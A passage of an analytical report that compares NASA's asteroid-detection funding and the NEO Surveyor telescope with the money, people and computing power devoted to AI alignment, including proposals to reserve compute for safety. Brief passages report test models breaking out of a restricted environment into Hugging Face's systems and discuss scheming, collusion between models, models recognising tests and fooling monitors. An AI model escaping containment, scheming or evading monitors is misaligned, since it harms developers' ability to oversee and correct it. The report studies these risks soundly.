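| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |
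| 2028 (projected in 2025) | $81.0 million | Operating NEO Surveyor after launch |

People already knew in 2005 that a large impact would be a disaster, so Dreier looks to politics to explain the funding increases. The first two followed changes in NASA's plans for astronauts. In 2009 a White House review called the programme to return people to the Moon "unsustainable" and suggested an asteroid as a stop on the way to more distant places. Months later NASA asked Congress for five times as much money for asteroid searches, arguing partly that astronauts might visit the objects. Its request for 2014 doubled the budget again, because NASA now wanted to tow a small asteroid to the Moon for astronauts to study and first had to find a suitable one.

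The third increase came from DART, which roughly tripled the asteroid budget. In 2017 the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next. The laboratory would manage DART, and Congress began paying for it in the 2017 budget, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier infers that members of Congress wanted to keep the laboratory in work. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

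### Other possible causes

Dreier's evidence is the timing of the funding increases and the wording of budget requests. Both support his claim, but the wording is weaker evidence than the timing because an agency asking for money gives whatever reasons it thinks Congress will like.

The timing of the first increase also fits another explanation. In early 2010, *Defending Planet Earth*, a report by the National Academies' National Research Council, reviewed the search for asteroids and ways to deflect them. Dreier agrees that the report helped by giving examples of what a larger budget could do. NASA's budget request for 2011 cited both the report and the plans for astronauts. The two appeared within months of each other, so we can't tell from the size of the request which mattered more.

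Chelyabinsk is a less likely cause of the second increase. The White House had already settled on $40 million for 2014 when an object 18 metres wide exploded above the Russian city on 15 February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. But Congress voted on the money after the explosion and gave the full amount. For 2011, it had provided only $7.8 million of the $20.8 million NASA requested. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, the explosion "galvanized interest" in the threat. It may have made the larger budget easier to defend without causing the request.

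In 2017, NASA dropped its plan to move an asteroid, but the search budget did not collapse. It should have if the needs of astronauts had been the only reason for the money. It seems more likely that asteroid searches got a larger budget because of those needs, and that the programme then had its own staff, contractors and supporters who could defend it.

The largest increase in dollars came after Dreier wrote, and his explanation fits it less well. The NEO Surveyor telescope accounted for $255.7 million of the $296.7 million budget in 2024. The remaining $41.0 million was almost exactly what the budget had been ten years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. SpacePolicyOnline reports that a 2019 National Academies study and the support of NASA's then-administrator, Jim Bridenstine, broke a long deadlock over the telescope. That looks more like successful persuasion, though it had a powerful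 supporter's help and came fourteen years after Congress had set the target.

The deadlock is evidence in the dispute between Polanyi and his critics. An earlier version of the telescope competed several times for a place in NASA's programme of planetary missions, where reviewers compare proposals on scientific merit. It reached the final stage but never won, because its main purpose was to protect people and its rivals were expected to produce more new science. The reviewers applied scientific standards as Polanyi described, and ranked the most useful instrument for finding dangerous asteroids below missions of exploration. NEO Surveyor went ahead only after NASA created a separate budget for asteroid defence.

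### The 2025 audit

The fullest account of the results is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the estimated near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, half of what the law had required by 2020. The share had risen from 24% in September 2014, or about two percentage points a year. At that pace NASA would need more than twenty years to reach the required 90%, and it will probably need longer because the easiest objects to find have already been found.

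Some recent discoveries came too late to be useful. Astronomers found the asteroid 2019 OK, which is 60–130 metres wide, on the day it flew past well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD, which could be up to 200 metres wide, only after it had gone by. The auditors estimate that if 2020 LD had hit Earth, it would have released as much energy as 200 million tonnes of TNT and levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

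In May 2025, the office in charge of this work had one full-time civil servant, one contractor, and several part-timers whose combined work equaled that of about three people. NASA's strategy assigns 42 tasks to this office and others across the agency, and some of those other offices did not know which of their staff were responsible. NASA's policy office drafted a critical study of these arrangements in 2023 but never released it because it expected resistance from senior managers. The asteroid office also wrote its own proposal for more staff and a more senior director. An official in the division above it agreed that the director should be more senior but told the auditors that other posts had to be dealt with first.

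The auditors also attribute NEO Surveyor's delay to funding. In 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost up to about $1 billion and to launch in the first half of 2026. NASA had projected that the project would need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023, but it requested only $39.9 million, although the project had no technical problems. Pam Melroy, then NASA's deputy administrator, said the agency "just had to set our priorities". Congress provided $90 million. Because the work was spread over more years, the estimated cost had risen to $1.6 billion by November 2022, and NASA was committing to launch only by June 2028.

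### NEO Surveyor in late 2026

The mission has since run ahead of the revised schedule. On 26 October NASA (2026) announced progress on the telescope's sunshade, its largest part. According to sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, technicians have fitted and tested the solar cells on the shade, which is about six metres long. The shade will let the telescope point within 45 degrees of the Sun. The asteroids most likely to hit the Earth have orbits like the Earth's and are easiest to find in that direction, where glare hampers telescopes on the ground. NEO Surveyor will detect the asteroids' heat, so it can also find dark ones.

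NASA now plans to launch the telescope in September 2027 or later. It has to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025), Amy Mainzer, who leads the mission, told Congress that reaching the 90% target would take 10–12 years of operation, while NASA expects to need at least 30 years without the telescope. Even on this schedule, NASA will reach the target in the late 2030s, nearly twenty years late.

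NEO Surveyor has also survived two attempts to cut NASA's science budget by almost half. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the mission $300.0 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The White House's 2027 request would end 53 science missions by the Planetary Society's count, but it would keep NEO Surveyor (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A House committee has proposed at least $283.7 million for the telescope (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*), and a Senate committee's bill would slightly increase NASA's science budget. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and senior senators expect to need another extension (Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

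The legal target probably did little to protect the telescope in 2026. The White House also kept Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and the Roman space telescope, neither of which has a legal target. All three were nearly built.

### How a survey lowers the estimated risk

A survey lowers the estimated risk because nearly every object it finds turns out to be harmless for the next century, which leaves fewer objects that might hit Earth. If it finds one on a collision course, people have time to deflect it or leave the area.

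Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimate that the chance of an object at least 140 metres wide hitting the Earth is about 9.1 in 100,000 a year. The table shows how much of that risk remains as the survey finds more objects, assuming that those found are harmless and were, before discovery, as likely to hit the Earth as the rest.

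| Share of objects found | Yearly chance from the others | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 24% (2014) | 6.9 in 100,000 | 0.7% |
| 45% (2025) | 5.0 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 90% (the legal target) | 0.9 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

Reaching the target would therefore bring the chance over a century below one in a thousand, the lower limit of the mid-range. Few other mid-range risks have such a clear method for reducing them below that limit. The calculation assumes that all the objects are equally dangerous, but those on Earth-like orbits are harder to see and more likely to hit. Nugent and colleagues estimate that the discoveries so far could remove between 38% and 55% of the risk.

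An impact by a 140-metre asteroid is more likely than an individual being struck by lightning, but this comparison exaggerates the danger to any one person. Lightning hits that person, whereas the asteroid hits somewhere on the Earth and would miss most people by thousands of kilometres. A funder needs the expected number of deaths to decide what a survey is worth.

### Is the spending proportionate?

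NASA's 2003 team estimated that after astronomers finished surveying large asteroids, impacts would still cause an average of about 300 casualties a year worldwide. About 17% would come from smaller impacts on land, 53% from waves raised by impacts at sea and 30% from large impacts that disrupt the climate. These figures are rough, and *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) notes that the damage depends on the asteroid's material, its angle of entry and how close it comes to a city. If every casualty is a death valued at $10 million, the expected loss is about $3 billion a year.

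Stokes's team expected the survey of 140-metre objects to cut the toll by at least 220 deaths a year, to fewer than 80. Finding 45% of the objects, half the goal of 90%, may have delivered about half of that cut. The expected toll would then be about 190 deaths a year now, and finishing the survey would lower it by another 110.

By the fair-share standard, which divides money in proportion to expected loss, the United States spends far too much on asteroids. If the rest of the programme received what NASA requested for 2026, the total was about $338 million, or $1.8 million per expected death. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and researching all those deaths at the same rate would cost more than $100 trillion a year, close to the world's entire economic output.

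The other standard is how much additional spending achieves, and NEO Surveyor does well by it. The remaining 110 expected deaths a year would fall to zero over about 11 years with the telescope and about 30 without it. If the risk falls steadily in both cases, the faster survey prevents 110 × (30 - 11)/2, or about 1,045 expected deaths. At a cost of $1.6 billion, that is $1.5 million for each death prevented, far less than the $10 million that American agencies would pay. If impacts at sea raised no dangerous waves, the cost would rise to about $3.3 million per death prevented, which is still acceptable. The calculation assumes that governments would act successfully on every warning.

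The estimate also counts lives saved anywhere in the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so NEO Surveyor would prevent about 43 expected American deaths, worth $430 million, or about a quarter of the telescope's cost. Shulman and Thornley could justify their package for the United States by counting American lives alone, but NEO Surveyor would fail the same test unless avoided property damage or scientific value were also counted. Asteroid detection benefits every country, so a government that ignored foreigners would fund too little of it.

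The inspector general treats the planned fall in spending to $81.0 million in 2028 as a threat to later missions, such as a rehearsal for inspecting a newly found asteroid at short notice. But a programme should cost less once it has launched its telescope, because a telescope is mostly a single large purchase. The projection still leaves $43.9 million for everything except NEO Surveyor. That may be too little, because NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin observatory in Chile will find many more asteroids for other telescopes to follow up. One existing observatory told the auditors that it was still using two old cameras that needed replacing.

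Jared Isaacman, now NASA's administrator, called asteroid defence "disproportionately underfunded" in February 2025, when the estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was near its peak (The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025)). That would have been fair in 2009, when NASA spent about $12,000 for each expected death and had no way to meet its target, but it is harder to defend now that Congress is paying for the telescope.

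### Unpredictable deaths

In their paper *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest a general reason why an agency with a legal duty and a cheap way to save lives spent so little for so long. Statistical lives are those of unidentified people whom a safety measure would save. The number at stake is predictable when many small, independent accidents cause the deaths, as on the roads, and unpredictable when a single rare catastrophe would cause them all. They argue that society takes more care to protect lives when the number at stake is predictable, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

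The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, names two of the reasons in its summary. One is that low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. Someone who searched a perfect record of the last thousand years for impacts by 140-metre asteroids would have a 91% chance of finding none, and might conclude that they don't happen.

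The other reason is that decision makers can gain by acting as if a small risk were even smaller. An official who runs a space agency for ten years and ignores 140-metre asteroids has a 99.9% chance of leaving before one hits, while an official who ignores 190 predictable deaths a year will have to explain them within months. Companies have a similar incentive, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. A firm worth $10 billion that risks causing a trillion-dollar accident has little reason to care about the $990 billion of damage it couldn't pay for.

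The unpredictable deaths are still just as important, and they become more predictable when a government considers many risks together. If a country faces a hundred unrelated hazards, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year, it should expect about one disaster a year. The government can plan for that, even though the agency responsible for any single hazard will usually see nothing happen. Lipsitch and colleagues suggest regulation and compulsory liability insurance as remedies. Insurance could work for a laboratory, which creates the danger and can pay a premium, but not for asteroids, because nobody is liable for them.

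Asteroid detection has been neglected even though the public seems to consider it important. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. Officials and scientists made the decisions that kept the detection budget low, and NASA's auditors describe a culture among them that values exploration above practical work. Public concern may therefore have little effect unless someone inside the agency has a reason to act on it.

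### What the two targets achieved

NASA reached the one-kilometre goal on a few million dollars a year because existing ground-based telescopes could find most objects of that size. It missed the 140-metre target by half because smaller objects are fainter, and finding enough of them in time required a new instrument. An agency can absorb a cheap mandate into its existing budget, but an expensive one has to compete with its other priorities. The 2005 law gave NASA no reason to put asteroids first, since it provided no money and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

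The 90% target was useful even though NASA missed it. The designers of the NEO Surveyor telescope used it as a specification, and outsiders could use it to measure exactly how far behind NASA was. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to meet the target. NASA agreed and later committed funds to the telescope. In 2022 Congress told NASA to give the mission priority and to report every year until it reached 90%. The 2025 audit uses the target as an example of a well-written goal, in contrast to vague aims such as increasing "contributions to international cooperation", which nobody could measure.

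The 90% target also excludes asteroids smaller than 140 metres. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk was far too small to count, and so is 2024 YR4. The 2003 team estimated that objects of at least 50–100 metres hit the Earth about ten times as often as those above 140 metres. NEO Surveyor will find some of these smaller asteroids, but NASA has no deadline for finding them.

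## How much effort alignment receives

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist, so NASA's auditors could report that the agency had found 45% of those it was looking for. Nobody has a comparable list of alignment problems that shows which are solved, so people who want to know whether the field is neglected count the papers, people, money and computing power that go into it. Most of these counts cover AI safety as a whole, which also includes preventing misuse of AI, so they overstate the effort on alignment.

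### Papers

The most detailed recent count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model was used to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: safety of advanced systems, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

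| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The language model's labelling mistakes probably don't explain the growth. It labelled only 0.3% of 2019 papers as safety papers, so it can't have wrongly included more than that. At the same error rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026 would be mistakes. The growth could still be exaggerated if more abstracts of ordinary papers now mention safety, because the model read only the abstracts.

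Besides conference papers, safety researchers publish many preprints, reports and blog posts. A keyword search of preprints that counted each paper once found 351 on safety in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The 2025 total is about five times the number of safety papers the conferences accepted that year.

A broader definition of safety gives a much higher count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024. It puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count for the same years was 585. ETO covers far more publications, but it also seems to define safety more broadly. One of its ten most prolific companies is Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, which suggests that the total includes work on the reliability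 of ordinary products. This broader field has grown more slowly. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's American count rose by 66% and its Chinese count by 365%, while safety papers at the three conferences increased about fortyfold.

### People

Commonly cited estimates put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. The 2025 figure comes from a list of 115 organisations. Its compiler found the organisations with the help of an AI search tool, looked at their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

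These estimates are rough. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff, but a reader thought the team had more than 40. It gives a Cambridge research centre 25 people, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its research was relevant. A more serious objection is that many academics study AI safety without belonging to an organisation that describes itself as working on it.

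The conference papers support that objection. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were, or 16%. Most of the growth therefore comes from researchers outside the organisations on the list, which helps explain why the number of papers has risen much faster than the headcount.

Training programmes give a newer indication of the field's size. A spring 2026 estimate put the number of people who would complete AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000–2,500. If three in ten found technical jobs in the field, they would double its 2025 technical workforce. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, though the share is probably lower for shorter and less selective programmes.

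### Money

Grants have grown faster than the headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone.

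The table shows the main private funders according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up every public grant from two of the funder's programmes.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's forecast |
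| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it planned to give |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
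| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion | |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some funders give money to others on the list, so the total counts a few grants twice. Macroscopic's budget also covers animal welfare, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Committed money also takes time to be spent. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, covers three.

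Governments have announced about $340 million for AI safety programmes, most of it since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute and its predecessors account for nearly half. Most of these budgets cover several years, and the money pays for testing companies' models as well as for research, so the total should not be added to the annual grants. Philanthropists are likely to give far more than governments in 2026.

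AI companies have given little to outside researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Manifund reports that the fund appears to be winding down. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia promised more, offering British safety and security researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. Companies keep their spending on their own safety teams mostly secret.

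### Computing power

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one of the few figures on how much effort safety work receives. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

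The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, which a large training run could easily make unusual. It excludes the chips that serve customers. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If research and development took between 30% and 70% of that, the 6% for safety would cost $0.7–1.7 billion a year. Anthropic's safety computing alone might therefore cost almost as much as all the grants in the table.

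OpenAI says that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system watches models for dangerous behaviour, which may well reduce risk, but the 20% is the overhead of running it and doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on alignment research.

Counting what companies publish is a poor substitute for disclosure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind from their titles. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many safety results. They also noted that developers rarely publish research that would help competitors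 build better models, so their publications overstate safety's share of their work.

### What should count

The conference papers cover 17 topics, and researchers disagree about which of them bear on controlling systems more capable than people. The largest topic is interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which mainly concern attacks on models and defences against them, have 783 papers together. The table shows how much the total shrinks as the definition of alignment narrows.

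| What counts as safety research | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Everything except attacks and defences | 1,545 | 2.8% |
| The same, without interpretability | 888 | 1.6% |
| The same, without alignment training | 431 | 0.8% |
| Only oversight of more capable systems, scheming, control, and models with planted faults | 212 | 0.4% |

The broadest definition of alignment gives eleven times as many papers as the narrowest. Only nine papers study control, which means limiting the damage that a model could do if it hid its aims from its developers (known as scheming). Only five study models with planted faults. Both counts are low partly because of where researchers in those areas choose to publish.

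The narrowest definition is too strict, because it excludes topics that can matter for highly capable systems. Much robustness research is meant to stop users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, which concerns misuse more than alignment. But developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that is easy to fool would be useless against a model with aims of its own. Interpretability might let auditors find a goal that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. A paper explaining how a small model does arithmetic may or may not help make that possible.

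Researchers disagree more sharply about alignment training. Most commercial chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It began as safety research and became a standard way to make products more useful. Preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Growiec and Prettner don't count it as alignment, and report a consensus that it won't work for systems that outperform people at everything, because people could no longer judge the answers reliably.

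"Consensus" is too strong a word. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that models have already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, and that developers have kept improving their alignment anyway. One reason is that developers have seen little scheming or collusion between models, so they can use models to check one another. If that continues, today's methods may be more relevant to later systems than Growiec and Prettner allow. The essay warns that models that did start scheming would be hard even to measure.

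A rising share of safety papers would not reassure some readers, who would count almost none of that work. One reply to Finke argued that no company does any safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without company safety teams because governments could then shut the companies down more easily.

Work that improves both safety and products also makes these figures harder to use as a guide to policy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research. Committing a share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety research also advances capability. In that case, a company could report more safety work while speeding up the development that work was meant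 to make safer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and apply common rules for which ones count as capability research. Without such rules, two companies doing identical work could report very different shares.

### Two yardsticks

In most of his simulations, Jones found it worthwhile to spend 1% of American GDP, which is about $280 billion a year. The $1.85 billion in grants expected for 2026 is about 0.7% of that amount. Even if companies' own work brought the total to $5 billion, spending would have to rise 56-fold to reach $280 billion.

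The gap looks much smaller when safety is compared with capability research. Safety accounts for 8.3% of the papers at the main conferences and 6% of Anthropic's research computing. For an equal split between safety and everything else, safety's share would need to be only about six times as large for papers and eight times as large for computing.

Jones's budget and spending on capability research are both poor targets for alignment research. Jones's budget covers more than research, and it assumes either a high estimate of the danger or very effective spending. The amount developers spend on making models more capable doesn't show how much it costs to make them safe, which could be far less than half of the research budget or more than all of it.

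The share also doesn't reflect changes in total spending. You's estimates show Anthropic's spending on computing growing about fourfold a year. If the company kept giving 6% of its research computing to safety, and research kept its share of the total, its spending on computing for safety would also grow about fourfold a year. That would be impressive if alignment stayed equally difficult, but more capable models may need much more work, especially if they learn to recognise tests.

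### Too little money or too few people

Growiec and Prettner think the underinvestment is "alarming". Part of their reasoning is that developers can't learn by trial and error if the first serious failure of a very capable system is irreversible. People then have to do the research before they see the harm, and companies won't fund all of it, since each captures only part of the benefit of preventing a disaster. Consistent with this, work that makes chatbots more obedient has flourished, while research on containing a model that resists its developers has barely appeared at the main conferences.

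There is also a reasonable case that alignment is not neglected. Safety's share of conference papers has grown 25-fold in seven years, and grants may more than triple in 2026. Companies also have commercial reasons to work on alignment, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or lies about having finished a task. According to the essay on four fake graphs, models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

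These incentives seem to work best once a danger is visible. After models it was testing broke out of their restricted environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, OpenAI built its monitoring system and paused some training for two weeks. But Constantin reports that OpenAI was also responding to internal tests of an unreleased model, which had done so well that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity. That model had not yet caused any harm. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in August, which must have been expensive.

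The shortage of experienced people is the strongest reason to doubt that more money would help quickly. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. By one estimate from 2026, only a few dozen people worldwide assess grants for AI safety. Laboratories also lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers. There are plenty of applicants, and many training fellowships accept fewer than 3% of them. But the field is short of people who can work independently or manage others, which takes years of experience that a larger budget can't supply.

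A small fund run through Manifund received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91. In July 2026 it divided its $1 million among 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 endorsed projects at the same rate would have cost less than $2 million, about a thousandth of the total grant money expected that year. Money for projects like these clearly exists, but it is harder to find someone with the time to read the applications, choose well and check what the researchers produce.

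A budget of $1.85 billion would employ 3,700 researchers at $500,000 each, six times the technical workforce of 2025. The money could be spent faster on chips, which could let existing researchers run much larger experiments. Coefficient Giving has encouraged the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets. AI systems can also take over some of the research. This help is welcome but unlikely to be a "magic bullet", according to the essay on four fake graphs, because alignment will need many rounds of experiments and companies will keep deploying models in the meantime.

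Gan's model gives an optimistic estimate of how much extra computing power for safety research could lower the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25% at full speed, diverting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 14% in the model. This result cannot settle the argument because it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which the two sides dispute.

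The least promising grants that funders still make would provide better evidence. If spending is far too low, these projects should do nearly as well as the average one, because many good ideas are still unfunded. If the field is short of people instead, quality should drop sharply as budgets grow. A large funder could test this by choosing at random among applications close to its cut-off, then having reviewers judge the applicants' work two years later without knowing which ones it funded. The test would cost little more than the grants themselves, but two years is a long time when the field's largest funder thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

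Developers could supply another part of the answer by reporting each quarter how much computing they use for safety research, divided by topic. If the total rises but nearly all of the increase goes to making products more reliable, then commercial incentives are supporting research that customers notice but not work on models that hide their aims. If research on oversight and control grows just as fast without outside pressure, the case for forcing companies to do more is weaker. A figure of 6% for a single week, with no breakdown by topic, is consistent with either possibility.

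## Reserving a share of money and computing power for alignment

Anthropic's 6% came from many separate decisions about who got chips that week. Under a reserved share, a company or government would instead set the figure in advance as a rule. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 20% would argue once, when they set the fraction, instead of every time the budget came up. The amount reserved would also grow with the industry. A reserved share guarantees resources but not what they achieve, unlike the asteroid law of 2005, which set a goal but provided no money.

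### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve computing power for alignment failed. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI was folding the work into its wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported.

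Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its share of computing power never came close to the promised 20%. Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation puts the real figure at 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The wording would have caused trouble even if OpenAI had tried to keep its promise. Quartz reports that, according to one source, OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, not this team. A fifth of the computing power a company owns on one date is also a fixed amount, so its share of the total shrinks as the company adds more. If the total doubles every six months, that share falls to 5% after a year and little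 more than 1% after two.

### Later proposals

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The money would pay for much more than alignment, including work to reduce bias and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The paper calls a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is true only if a good part of the other two-thirds goes to something other than capabilities.

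The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would divide up all of a company's computing power, not just its research budget. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to nonprofits. The full version would apply once AI can do all of a software engineer's work. Before then, the project recommends pilots with a safety minimum of 5–20%.

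The two proposals are closer than they look. If a company uses 55% of its computing power for research and development, a third of that is about 18% of the total. With the same split, Anthropic's 6% of research computing is about 3% of the total.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also asks for 25%. The figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. This gives some idea of what a dangerous industry can afford. But reactor designers mostly know which safeguards to buy, whereas much of the money for alignment would pay for finding out what works.

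A government could also raise the money by taxing AI chips. According to Gan, Jones ends his paper on AI risk by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research. A 2% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $2 billion, slightly more than all the safety grants expected in 2026. Revenue would rise as companies built more data centres, and their managers could not divert it to products. However, the tax would also fall on buyers whose work carries no catastrophic risk.

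No such rule applies to the leading American developers. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, but Gan points out that it sets aside no computing power for safety research.

### Choosing a share before anyone knows the risk

None of these fractions is derived from an estimate of the danger. Choosing them this way can still be reasonable when nobody can narrow the estimate.

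Suppose a country spends $100 billion on AI research and must decide how much to reserve for safety. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and experts agree only that its probability is between 0.1% and 20%. Reserving 10% of the budget would remove 30% of the risk, the next 10% another 15%, and the next 10% another 7.5%. Every dollar reserved costs a dollar's worth of other research.

The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice the country could have made if it had known the true probability. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, the country picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. In the table, total cost is the money reserved plus the expected loss that remains, and all costs are in billions of dollars.

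| Share reserved | Total cost if the risk is 0.1% | Total cost if it is 20% | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 200.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 150.0 | 9.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 130.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 125.0 | 29.5 | 0 | 29.5 |

The rule gives 20%. Each option's cost rises linearly with the probability, while the lowest available cost rises more and more slowly. Regret is therefore always largest at one end of the probability range, so only the two ends need checking.

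If a country instead followed whichever estimate people had accepted in the latest debate, it would reserve nothing in a year when that estimate was 0.1%, 10% when it was 5%, and 30% when it was 20%. Research teams can't grow and shrink that fast. If safety research might remove no risk at all, the largest regret from reserving 20% rises only from 19.6 to 20.0, which is still the lowest in the table.

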